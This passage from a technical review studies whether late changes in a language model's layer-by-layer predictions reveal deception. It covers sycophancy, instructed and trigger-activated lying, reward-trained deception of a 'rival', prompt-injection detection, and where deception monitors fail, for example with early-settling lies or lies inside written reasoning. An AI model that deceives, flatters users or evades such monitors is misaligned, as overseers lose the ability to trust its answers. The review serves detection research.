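The rule fails in the last row because it compares "Paris" only with "Lyon", so it doesn't detect that "Paris" has lost its lead to "I", which might begin a refusal such as "I can't answer that". In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about social values. When a model refused, they took the logits at its first output token and rescaled the probabilities of the valid survey answers to sum to 1. On sensitive questions, these rescaled probabilities matched human survey data slightly better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690 out of 1). The ordering of the named answers therefore stayed informative even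 when a refusal ranked first. The study looked only at the final layer, so it doesn't show whether any named answer had led at an earlier layer.

#### Naming the answers in advance

The rule therefore needs a list of answers that includes refusals and other likely ways of avoiding the question. If the list has more than two answers, each answer's margin should be measured against the highest-scoring other answer at that layer.

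An answer can cover several spellings, or even a large set of tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses prompts that call for a year later than a given one. It adds the probabilities of all correct two-digit endings and subtracts those of all incorrect ones. The paper reports this probability difference alongside the logit difference because logits can mislead when the total probability of other tokens varies greatly.

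Choosing the rival tokens only after seeing the output weakens the rule, because the final top token is then ahead by construction. Any other token that led for three layers and then fell clearly behind would count, including in harmless changes such as "Texas" being replaced by "Austin" when a question requires an intermediate step. The rule would do little more than list changes in the top token, excluding near ties.

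### Why studies use both logits and probabilities

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of letter counting, uses two measures of the same competition between answers. To find out which parts of the model support the correct count, it uses a logit difference:

Δ = z(correct) − average z of the two most probable wrong counts

To measure how far the correct count loses out, it uses a probability gap:

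Δ_p = P(predicted answer) − P(correct answer)

The logit difference suits the search for components because the final state is the sum of what each component added. Once the normalisation is fixed, the components' contributions to Δ add up to its total. Probabilities don't add up this way, because a component's effect on a probability depends on the starting value. For example, multiplying an answer's odds by ten raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.91, but from 0.001 to only 0.010.

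The same distortion occurs near certainty, which is why *Forbidden Facts* (2023) favours log-odds over probability differences. However, the probability gap always lies between −1 and 1, and it shows how much the change would affect the model's actual answers.

The choice of measure can change an experiment's conclusions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL as it recalled facts, and calculated the ratio of the effect at the subject's last token to the effect at other positions. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller effect by logit difference.

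For two named answers, the logit difference and the probability difference always have the same sign. The letter-counting study's Δ can differ in sign from the probability difference because it averages the rivals. Suppose the correct count has a logit of 2 and the two wrong counts have logits of 3 and 0. Then Δ is +0.5, which under the paper's interpretation means a preference for the correct count. But the correct count has a probability of only 0.26, against 0.71 for the stronger rival. A test for reversals therefore has to compare the correct count with its strongest rival, not with the average.

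### A widening gap is not yet a reversal

The letter-counting study found large changes in the last layers. Qwen2.5-3B tended to answer "1" whatever the word, and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. The gap between the predicted and correct answers widened by about 4 points at the second-to-last layer's perceptron, 9 at the last layer's attention and 8 at its perceptron. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last perceptron.

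The results are averages over about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly. In each, the predicted answer is ahead at the output, but the correct one may never have been ahead. For example, if three counts each had a third of the probability and the last layer raised "1" to 0.60 and lowered the other two to 0.20 each, the gap would widen from 0 to 0.40 without any answer losing a lead.

The evidence that the correct count was present comes mainly from probes, classifiers trained on the model's internal states. The probes recovered the count well at the end of the word, but less well at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. This shows that the model has information it fails to use, but it doesn't establish a late reversal as defined here, because a probe can recover an answer that never ranked first in the decoded prediction.

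#### Agreement with a user's mistake

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, either alone or with a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the suggested answer 63.7% of the time on average.

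They then followed the options through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens, using a decision score:

DS(x) = (z_x − lowest z) / (highest z − lowest z)

The lowest-ranked option scores 0 and the highest-ranked scores 1. On plain questions, the correct answer moved ahead of the other options in the later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the preference shifted towards the user's answer, with a turning point near layer 19 of 32.

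Wang and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the predictions for the plain and opinion prompts at each layer. They place the peak around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in others. Either way, the peak comes after the turning point, and they infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

A simpler explanation for the delay could be that the two measures compare different things. The decision score compares the answers within one prediction and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, however little probability they hold. KL compares two prompts over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the four options hold 1% of the probability at layer 19, with A at 0.6% and B at 0.2% for the plain prompt and those values swapped for the opinion prompt. If every other token has the same probability under both prompts, the KL divergence is 0.0044.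 If, a few layers later, the options hold all of the probability in the same proportions, KL is 0.44, a hundred times larger, although the preference between the answers hasn't changed.

The rescaling also makes the decision score a poor guide to the size of a lead. Logits of 10.01, 10.00, 9.99 and 9.98 give scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the same as logits of 13, 12, 11 and 10.

When the prompt included the user's opinion, the correct answer never gained a strong lead on average. The override in the paper's title is relative to how the model would have responded to the plain prompt. A late reversal requires an answer to lose its lead within a single run, so the combined rule would flag nothing in the average trajectory. Individual questions could still contain reversals that don't show up in the average.

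*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found the late fall that was missing in Llama-3.1-70B in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The difference in log-odds between prompts with honest and sycophantic outcomes peaked at 20.1 in Gemma, 73% of the way through the layers, and at 6.6 in Mistral, 94% of the way through. These peaks were 127% and 89% above the final values, which were therefore about 8.9 and 3.5, so the difference shrank but stayed positive.

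Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, measured the answer margin itself, using tuned lenses they trained for three models. The margin is the logit of the answer the model gave without the bias minus the logit of the answer the prompt's bias favoured. In Qwen2.5-7B, the margin on unbiased prompts stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose. On biased prompts, it leaned towards the biased answer at the final layer.

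They did find that the margin changed sign during the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning corrected the answer, the margin began on the biased side and moved to the other. These changes aren't late reversals either, because they took place over many tokens, each with its own pass through all the layers. But they show why the sign is useful, since a KL divergence between the start and end of the reasoning wouldn't distinguish a move towards the bias from a move away from it.

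#### Words the model must not use

*Semantic Gravity Wells* tested 2,500 questions with and without an instruction not to use the natural answer. Without the instruction, on the questions where the model was most likely to give that answer, the forbidden word's final probability was 0.93 in cases where the model obeyed once instructed and 0.94 in cases where it didn't. With the instruction, the probability fell from its peak near layer 25 to 0.22 when the model obeyed and rose to 0.86 when it didn't.

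The study found that, at the last layer, the perceptron added 9.7 to the forbidden word's logit in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8. Copying in the last layer's state from the run without the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.38 in the successes. This confirms, without relying on a lens, that the late states carry the instruction's effect.

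The probability curves track only one word, so they don't give an answer margin. They show that the word is in the lead only when it has more than half of the probability. To check for a late reversal, the researcher would have to name the permitted alternatives, such as "city" or "capital" when "Paris" is forbidden, and the model may choose a different one for every question.

### Trajectories in which the leader changes

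*In-Context Fixation* reports the clearest change of sign, in Llama-3.2-1B prompted with misleading worked examples. On questions about dogs, a layer's prediction counts as correct when "dog" is more probable than "cat", so accuracy is the share of questions with a positive answer margin. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% at layers 9 to 11 to zero by layer 14, which means the margin changed sign on almost every question. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margins, so some of the leads could have been small.

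The logit lens may also be biased. "Dog" was the right answer to every question scored, so a lens that favoured "dog" over "cat" at layers 9 to 11 would produce the same perfect accuracy. This is worth checking because accuracy on the control prompts also reached nearly 100% in those layers, although the model's final answers to them were right only 49% of the time. The paper argues that any bias cancels out because both kinds of prompt use the same lens. That would remove the bias from the comparison between the prompts, but it wouldn't show that the model had computed the right answer by layer 9.

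Running the lens on questions about cats, with examples all labelled "dog", would settle it. The paper reversed the labels this way but measured only the model's output, where it found the same collapse. It also copied activations from control runs into the misled runs, and copying five layers recovered 89% of the lost probability. This shows that those layers carry the effect of the misleading examples, but again it doesn't show that "dog" had led before.

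#### Tests of introspection

Another candidate comes from experiments on whether models can detect interference with their own internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector representing a concept, such as bread or death, to the middle layers of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt gave no further explanation, the model almost always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

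Under the logit lens, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. "Yes" held more than half of the probability, and so was the leading answer, for about five layers before "no" overtook it. On average, then, these trajectories meet the definition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summed the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and its Chinese equivalent, so a change of spelling or language can't explain the drop.

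The gap between runs with and without an injection, both read through the same lens, was largest at those layers, so the high probability of "yes" is not just a fixed bias of the lens. The lens may still affect how steeply that probability falls at the end. A tuned lens might hide part of the fall if the model regularly turns "yes" into "no" in its last layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar late fall in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times the ratio in control runs. The injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions whose answer was plainly "no", so injection doesn't simply make the models say "yes".

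A ratio relative to a control doesn't show which answer led. If the odds of "yes" in the control were 1 to 10,000, a thousandfold increase would bring them to 1 to 10. The margin would rise from −9.2 to −2.3, a large change, but "no" would be ahead throughout. Plotting the margin itself, with a line at zero, would provide evidence for or against a reversal.

### How often the leader changes late

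A rule for detecting reversals is more useful if reversals are rare on ordinary questions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) provide some evidence on how rare they are in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They ranked the option letters at every layer of four models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Before a certain layer, the models' accuracy was close to chance. At that layer the eventual answer rose sharply in the ranking, and afterward the order mostly stayed the same.

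Their averages can be used to estimate roughly how often another option was leading at that point. In Qwen3-4B, the average rank of the eventual answer at layer 25 was between 1.01 and 1.09, depending on the dataset. Each question on which another option led raises the total of the ranks by at least 1, so another option led on at most 1% to 9% of questions. A lead held at that layer must therefore rarely have been reversed later.

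Llama-3.1-8B was less settled, with an average rank between 1.42 and 1.97. Since an option can't rank below fourth, a different option must have led on at least 14% to 32% of questions. Accuracy mostly rose afterwards, so many of the later changes were corrections. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32, so at least nine of the 100 questions lost a correct answer that had been leading. Some of these leads may have been near ties, so a count of late reversals needs margins as well as ranks.

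### What a fair comparison of the measures would require

No published study appears to have scored all these measures on the same set of labelled reversals. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It tests how well several measures of the difference between a compressed model and its original predict the share of positions where the top token changes. Total variation predicted this share best. Across baselines, the ratio of the share of changed tokens to total variation varied by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.54 for Hellinger distance, 3.6 for the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 4.0 for the square root of KL. Within one baseline, total variation's advantage was small, with a median error of 1.6% compared with 2.4% for the square root of KL.

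KL did worse across baselines because the study averages it over positions before taking the square root. Suppose every position in one text has a KL of 0.02, while in another text one position in a hundred has a KL of 2 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.02, but in the second at most 1% of the top tokens can have changed. Average total variation is much less affected by how unevenly the change is spread.

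This result supports using total variation to estimate how many answers changed, but not to detect individual reversals, because the swap and the sharpening step have the same total variation.

Other comparisons are less directly related to late reversals. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compared Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL and a similarity measure on internal states for measuring how late a prediction settles. It preferred Jensen-Shannon and suggested that KL's results were inconsistent because early predictions put probability on many tokens that later fall to almost zero. Rana tested measures on wrong answers labelled by whether the model could pick the right answer from a list. The right answer's rank in the output separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.82 in four models, against 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence. The AUC is the chance that a measure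 scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These cases were near misses rather than reversals, but they also show that it helps to know which answer to look for.

A direct comparison would need labels that don't come from the measures being tested. The definition of a late reversal uses the answer margin, so a rule based on the margin would get a perfect score if the same lens supplied the labels. A researcher could instead create reversals by altering a late layer so that it swaps the odds of two named answers whenever the prompt contains a certain marker, and use the unaltered model for comparison. The negative cases should include sharpening steps, near ties that flip through rounding, and answers that merely become less likely.

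Natural cases need a different kind of label, which can come from removing late components. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studied models that had seen false worked examples and removed parts of their late layers. In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads improved accuracy about as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the perceptrons had a much smaller effect. If an answer comes back when the late components are removed, those components probably displaced it, regardless of what a lens shows. Removing components can also change the answer for unrelated reasons, so the test should also remove other components of similar size for comparison.

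The next step would be to set each measure's threshold on some models and score the measure on others, using both the logit lens and a tuned lens. The score should include how many false alarms the measure raises when reversals occur at a realistic frequency. Suppose reversals occur in 2% of predictions, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

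## Does a late reversal show that a model is deceiving or hiding an answer?

A late reversal shows only that one answer led in the decoded predictions and then lost its lead. To call this deception, a researcher must also establish that the model had the true answer and gave the false one in order to mislead.

### Reversal, knowledge and purpose

The reversal is the easiest part to establish. The answer margin can show it, ideally under two lenses, and removing or replacing the late components should bring back the earlier answer.

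Researchers usually look for evidence of knowledge in a model's behaviour first. If a model answers correctly when asked plainly, in several wordings, it probably didn't guess. But this doesn't show that the correct answer played any part in the run where the model gave a false one. To show that, researchers need a signal from the same run that tracks the correct answer even when the output is false, and they have to rule out that the signal only copies something in the prompt.

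*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines lying as knowingly generating a falsehood to achieve an ulterior objective, unlike hallucination, which is unintentional. A prediction trajectory contains only token probabilities, so it can't show whether the model has such an objective. Better evidence would be a model that, without being told to lie, answers the same question truthfully except when lying would help it achieve an objective.

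The best-supported reversal described so far is the late switch from "yes" to "no" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found. "Yes" was the correct answer, and its probability rose only after an injection, so the model probably had some information about the injection. The experiment gives no evidence that the model aimed to mislead. A model that had learned in training to deny unusual inner states could produce the same late switch.

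### Lying on instruction

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, looked for traces of lying in the trajectory. The idea came from the psychological finding that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. They told models to complete statements either truthfully or with a lie. They kept only the statements on which a model managed both, so a false completion counted as a lie only if the same model could also give the true one.

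Their main results come from zephyr-7b-beta on a dataset called Statements1000. They applied the logit lens at the last token before the answer and followed three quantities through the layers:

- The probability of the answer that the model went on to give rose earlier, and higher, when the model told the truth.
- The entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, was lower in the middle and later layers for true answers.
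- The KL divergence of the final output from each layer's prediction started higher for true answers, but then fell earlier and faster.

The pattern was similar in two Llama chat models (7 and 13 billion parameters) and under a tuned lens. It was stronger on a dataset about cities and much weaker on FreebaseStatements, where the model was less often able to give the true answer.

Dombrowski and Corlouer themselves think most of the effect arises because there are many more ways to lie than to tell the truth. Suppose a model told to be truthful gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and ten other cities 0.001 each. Told to lie, it gives "Paris" 0.01 and the other cities 0.099 each. The entropy rises from 0.08 to 2.34 and the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.099, although there is no more uncertainty about the capital of France. If the only options were "true" and "false", one would get 0.99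 and the other 0.01 under either instruction, so the entropy would be the same.

The number of possible lies can also explain why the KL curve starts higher for the truth. If an early layer spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, then

KL(final‖layer) = ln V − entropy of the final output

For a vocabulary of 32,000, that gives 10.29 for the truthful prediction above and 8.04 for the lie. An honest answer to "Name a city in France" would also start lower than "Paris", because several answers are acceptable. The curves follow only the answer the model gave, so they can't show whether the true answer was ahead at earlier layers when the model lied.

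#### True or false

Dombrowski and Corlouer suggested repeating the work with binary choices. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had already used true-false questions, though its aim was to find where in the model lying happens. In Llama-2-70b-chat, probing, patching and concept erasure (which removes information about a concept from the internal states) identified the same five layers, and interventions confirmed that parts of the model played a causal role in lying.

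*Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, a series of blog posts, tracked how models lie about whether a statement is true, layer by layer. It used scientific statements that each model could judge correctly, and told the model to answer either honestly or "in a lying manner". In Llama-2-7b-chat, the internal states for the two instructions separated at around layer 8, and those for true and false statements at around layer 13. The direction from true to false statements was about the same under both instructions there, but by layer 19 the two directions were opposite. In Qwen-1.8b-chat, which never lied when told to, the two directions stayed nearly parallel through the last layer.

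The series concludes that the model works out the correct answer and then inverts it. The early agreement suggests that, under either instruction, the model represents whether a statement is true. It doesn't show that the model was about to answer truthfully, because a liar also needs to know which answer to avoid. The series also compares internal states, not decoded predictions, so it can't establish that the decoded prediction ever favored "true" over "false", as a late reversal requires.

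Neither study repeated the entropy and KL curves, so they don't show how much of the 2024 result would hold with two possible answers. Both also instructed the model to lie, so its lies followed the user's request and didn't mislead the user.

### A detector that works when the truth can't be read

If models often computed the truth and suppressed it late, a lens should recover it from the middle layers. Nyoma (2026) tested this in *Rift* on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case they gave a wrong answer. The logit lens recovered the truth from intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases, so a monitor that waited for the true answer to appear would have missed most of these lies.

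The failure doesn't prove that the truth was absent. According to Nyoma, it happened because GPT-2's intermediate states don't decode cleanly through the final unembedding, and a tuned lens might have recovered more.

Counting how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers worked much better. In GPT-2 small, this count separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.92, and lies from the errors of a "naive liar", a copy of the model trained only on wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.97. Computing the count doesn't require a list of possible answers. It can show that the prediction was unstable, but not whether the true answer was among the tokens that ranked first.

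Nyoma's main detector doesn't decode predictions at all. It stacks the internal states at all positions of a layer into a matrix and computes the residual rank:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

A high value means eight directions are too few to describe the states well. In GPT-2 small, the average was 0.165 for lies, 0.076 for honest answers and 0.077 for the naive liar. Nyoma interprets the difference as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output, because the naive liar gives the same wrong answers without that conflict.

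One problem is that longer prompts tend to have a higher residual rank. A prompt of eight tokens or fewer scores exactly zero, because its matrix has at most eight nonzero singular values. Only the lying prompts contained the trigger, so they were longer than the naive liar's. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, lies scored 0.238 and honest answers 0.160. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, their score rose to 0.179, so length accounted for about a quarter of that gap. Every lie still scored above its honest counterpart. The control for knowledge is also imperfect, because the naive liar started as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have kept some facts from its original training.

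*Rift* comes closer to testing purpose with a bluffing game, in which a model had to make the user believe something false and invent the lie itself. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11 of 35, and all of these lies had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question. The prompt still supplied the goal, however, and Nyoma notes that deception arising from a model's own learned objectives remains untested.

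These perfect scores come from comparing a lie with a truthful answer to the same question. A deployed monitor normally has only one answer to score, so it can't make this comparison. Without the pairing, hallucinated answers from the smallest Qwen model scored 0.208 on residual rank and honest ones 0.176, which suggests that the measure partly tracked uncertainty.

### The truth can stay readable after a readout flips

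*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a readout can turn against the truth in late layers, as if the model had erased or hidden it, while the truth remains fully recoverable. The study uses linear probes instead of a lens.

Jayabahu's experiment uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer on every trial, then trained a probe on ally trials to predict the true bit. On rival trials, the probe's AUC at the final layer was 0.006, so when two trials had different bits, it almost always ranked them in the wrong order.

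This happened because the probe was trained only on trials with an ally. In those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so the probe could have learned to detect either. With a rival they are opposites, so an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit is also an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, recovered the true bit from the same final-layer states with an AUC of 1.000.

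The first probe's AUC, plotted by depth, would look like a late reversal. In one training run it was perfect in earlier layers, but had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42, 0.008 by layer 27 and zero from layer 29 onwards. The second probe stayed at 1.000 from layer 4 to the end. Jayabahu found the same contrast during training in Llama-3.1-8B. As the model learned to deceive, the final-layer reading fell from 1.000 to zero, while the middle-layer reading was between 0.86 and 1.000 at every checkpoint.

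At the last layer, a lens's decoded prediction is the model's actual output, so it must favour the false answer whenever the model gives one. If the true answer loses its lead in the late layers, that shows how the output came about, but not whether the internal state still encodes the true answer.

The fact that a probe can recover the true bit is still weak evidence that the model holds a hidden belief. The prompt contained the bit, so the probe may have picked up a stored copy. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could recover it only after layer 16, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

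The model may also not use the information a probe finds. When Jayabahu pushed the internal states of the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that best revealed the truth, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

The game offers better evidence about purpose than instructed lying does, because the reward-trained model's answers depended on the audience and on what training had rewarded. Two other trained models, however, gave rivals the same bit on every trial. That bit was false about half the time by chance, so the models appeared to deceive rivals at that rate. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting deception rates separately for each value of the truth.

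### Monitors built on trajectories

Several studies have trained detectors on whole trajectories instead of looking for one reversal. Most of them detect mistakes or unusual inputs, not deception.

Belrose and colleagues tested their tuned lens on prompt injection, an attack that inserts text telling a model to ignore its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer. Their detector, trained without any examples of attacks, recorded the log probability of every answer option at each layer and flagged trajectories unlike those of normal prompts. The baseline measured how far the model's state at a single middle layer was from its states on normal prompts.

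Liu and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Its inputs were their lens features, which include the output token's rank and cross-entropy at every layer and the entropy of the whole prediction. Their baselines included asking the model how confident it was.

Three projects from 2026 follow related ideas:

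- Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, followed the logits of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites, and trained a small network to judge whether a statement was true. They compared it with a probe of the full internal state.
- Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, measured the lengths and turning angles of a state's steps, within directions that separate the top token from its closest competitors.
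- Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, built an uncertainty score from how steadily and how early the correct next token rose in rank, and how long it stayed near the top.

| Monitor | Detects | Score | Baseline | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | injected prompts | AUC 0.64 to 1.00 | distance of one middle-layer state from normal | AUC 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Liu and colleagues, TriviaQA | wrong answers | AUC 0.75 to 0.85 | confidence the model reports in its answer | AUC 0.51 to 0.78 |
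| Liu and colleagues, MMLU | wrong answers | AUC 0.71 to 0.94 | confidence the model reports in its answer | AUC 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Lee and Yoshinaga | false statements | accuracy 74% to 91% | probe of the full internal state | accuracy 75% to 91% |
| Jeong and colleagues | hallucinated answers | AUC 0.52 to 0.76 | none in the results table | none |
| Rathi | wrong next-token predictions | AUC 0.815 | final-layer probability | AUC 0.778 |

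The ranges from Belrose and colleagues are across tasks, those from Liu and colleagues and from Lee and Yoshinaga are across models, and those from Jeong and colleagues are across both. For Belrose and colleagues, the table gives results for the better of two outlier detectors on most tasks.

The trajectory was often no better than a simpler signal. On five of the nine injection tasks, the tuned-lens detector and the single-layer baseline both scored 1.00. The tuned-lens detector was clearly better on only one task, ARC-Challenge, where it scored 0.81 and the baseline scored 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and Yoshinaga's detector was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model's own true-or-false answers.

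Rathi's score has a more serious problem as a monitor, because it follows the correct token, which must be known in advance. Someone who already knew that token could compare it with the output and wouldn't need a detector.

Liu and colleagues give the best evidence that intermediate layers add useful information. Their classifiers did better using only the layers before the last than using only the last layer. However, we can't tell from a low score whether a wrong answer is a lie or an honest mistake.

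None of these papers swapped the measure of difference while keeping everything else the same. Belrose and colleagues swapped the lens, which changed the results a lot on some tasks. On QNLI, for example, the same outlier detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.68 with the logit lens.

Liu and colleagues came closest to swapping one measure for another when they also trained a classifier on the Jensen-Shannon divergence across each layer's perceptron. It scored 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU, well below the other lens features. The divergence measures how much one part of a layer changed the prediction, while rank and cross-entropy measure how well the prediction already supports the output token, so the result is not evidence that KL or Hellinger distance would have done better in its place.

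### Lies that a reversal detector would miss

A lie can settle too early to count as a late reversal. *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* describes an inversion in Llama-2-7b-chat that was complete by layer 19 of 32. A late reversal requires the first answer to lose its lead in the last third of the layers, after layer 21. Allowing earlier changes would catch more such lies, but it would also flag more intermediate steps, such as "Texas" giving way to "Austin".

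The token being examined may also not contain the answer. Llama-2-7b-chat often started its lies with "\*wink wink\*", so the first token revealed nothing about the answer. Long names and spelling variants cause a similar problem because each token carries only part of the answer's probability.

Lee and Yoshinaga reduce the spelling problem by grouping variants such as "True", "true" and "TRUE". However, they average the logits within each group, which can hide a change. If the logit of "True" rises by 3 and that of "TRUE" falls by 3, the average stays the same, although the group's total probability may have risen many times over. Adding the probabilities within each group avoids this problem.

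A model that reasons in writing can lie without any reversal at the answer. If it writes several paragraphs that lead to a false conclusion, that conclusion is already in the text when the model reaches the answer, and every layer may favour it. Jayabahu cites a study by Panfilov and colleagues in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one deceptive model but failed on another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. A monitor could examine every token of the reasoning, but the decision to mislead might not appear at any token as a competition between two answers. A model can also mislead with true statements, in which case there is no false answer to detect.

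### Reversals with innocent causes

Ordinary error correction can look the same as suppressed truth. Lee and Yoshinaga found that "True" tends to rise earlier than "False" regardless of the statement. So when a model correctly rejects a false statement, "True" may lead for several layers before "False" overtakes it, and a detector that looks for late reversals would flag the correct answer. Lee and Yoshinaga suggest that the early rise might reflect a tendency to agree, but it might also come from a lens biased towards the word "True".

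Formatting can also cause false alarms. Gemma-2-27b often put its answers in bold, so the first token of the reply was a pair of asterisks. If "false" led in the middle layers and the asterisks overtook it at the end, the top token would change, but the reply would still be "false". Refusals and instructions to avoid a word also displace a leading answer without any intent to deceive. The earlier cases of sycophancy and miscounted letters are hard to classify because the right answer can be displaced with no sign of a purpose.

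Late changes in a model's prediction are common even in ordinary text. Rathi classified 36,323 tokens from news, scientific abstracts, stories, tweets and code. In 17% of cases, the correct token rose sharply in rank only in the last quarter of the layers. Few of these cases may be reversals between two strong answers, but a monitor for deception would still have to ignore these late changes.

### How many alarms would be real?

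Deceptive answers may be much rarer than the reversals in the earlier example, which made up 2% of predictions. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the detector still catches 90% of those and flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

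Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the detector could flag at most 0.09% of honest answers, about one in 1,100. Most of the studies above test on sets where the cases to be detected are common, and in *Rift*'s paired comparisons exactly half of the answers are lies. Their scores therefore give little idea of how a detector would perform when only one answer in 1,000 is a lie.

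Checking every token makes false alarms more likely. If a detector flagged 5% of harmless tokens independently, it would almost certainly flag at least one token in an honest answer of 200 tokens. To flag only 5% of honest answers, it would need a far lower false-alarm rate per token.

The alarms can still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely, because a flagged answer in this example is about 18 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged answers, would leave 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones, so about a quarter would be real. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes. Two measures computed from the same lens would probably share many mistakes. Asking the question again without the suspected incentive would give evidence that doesn't depend on the lens.
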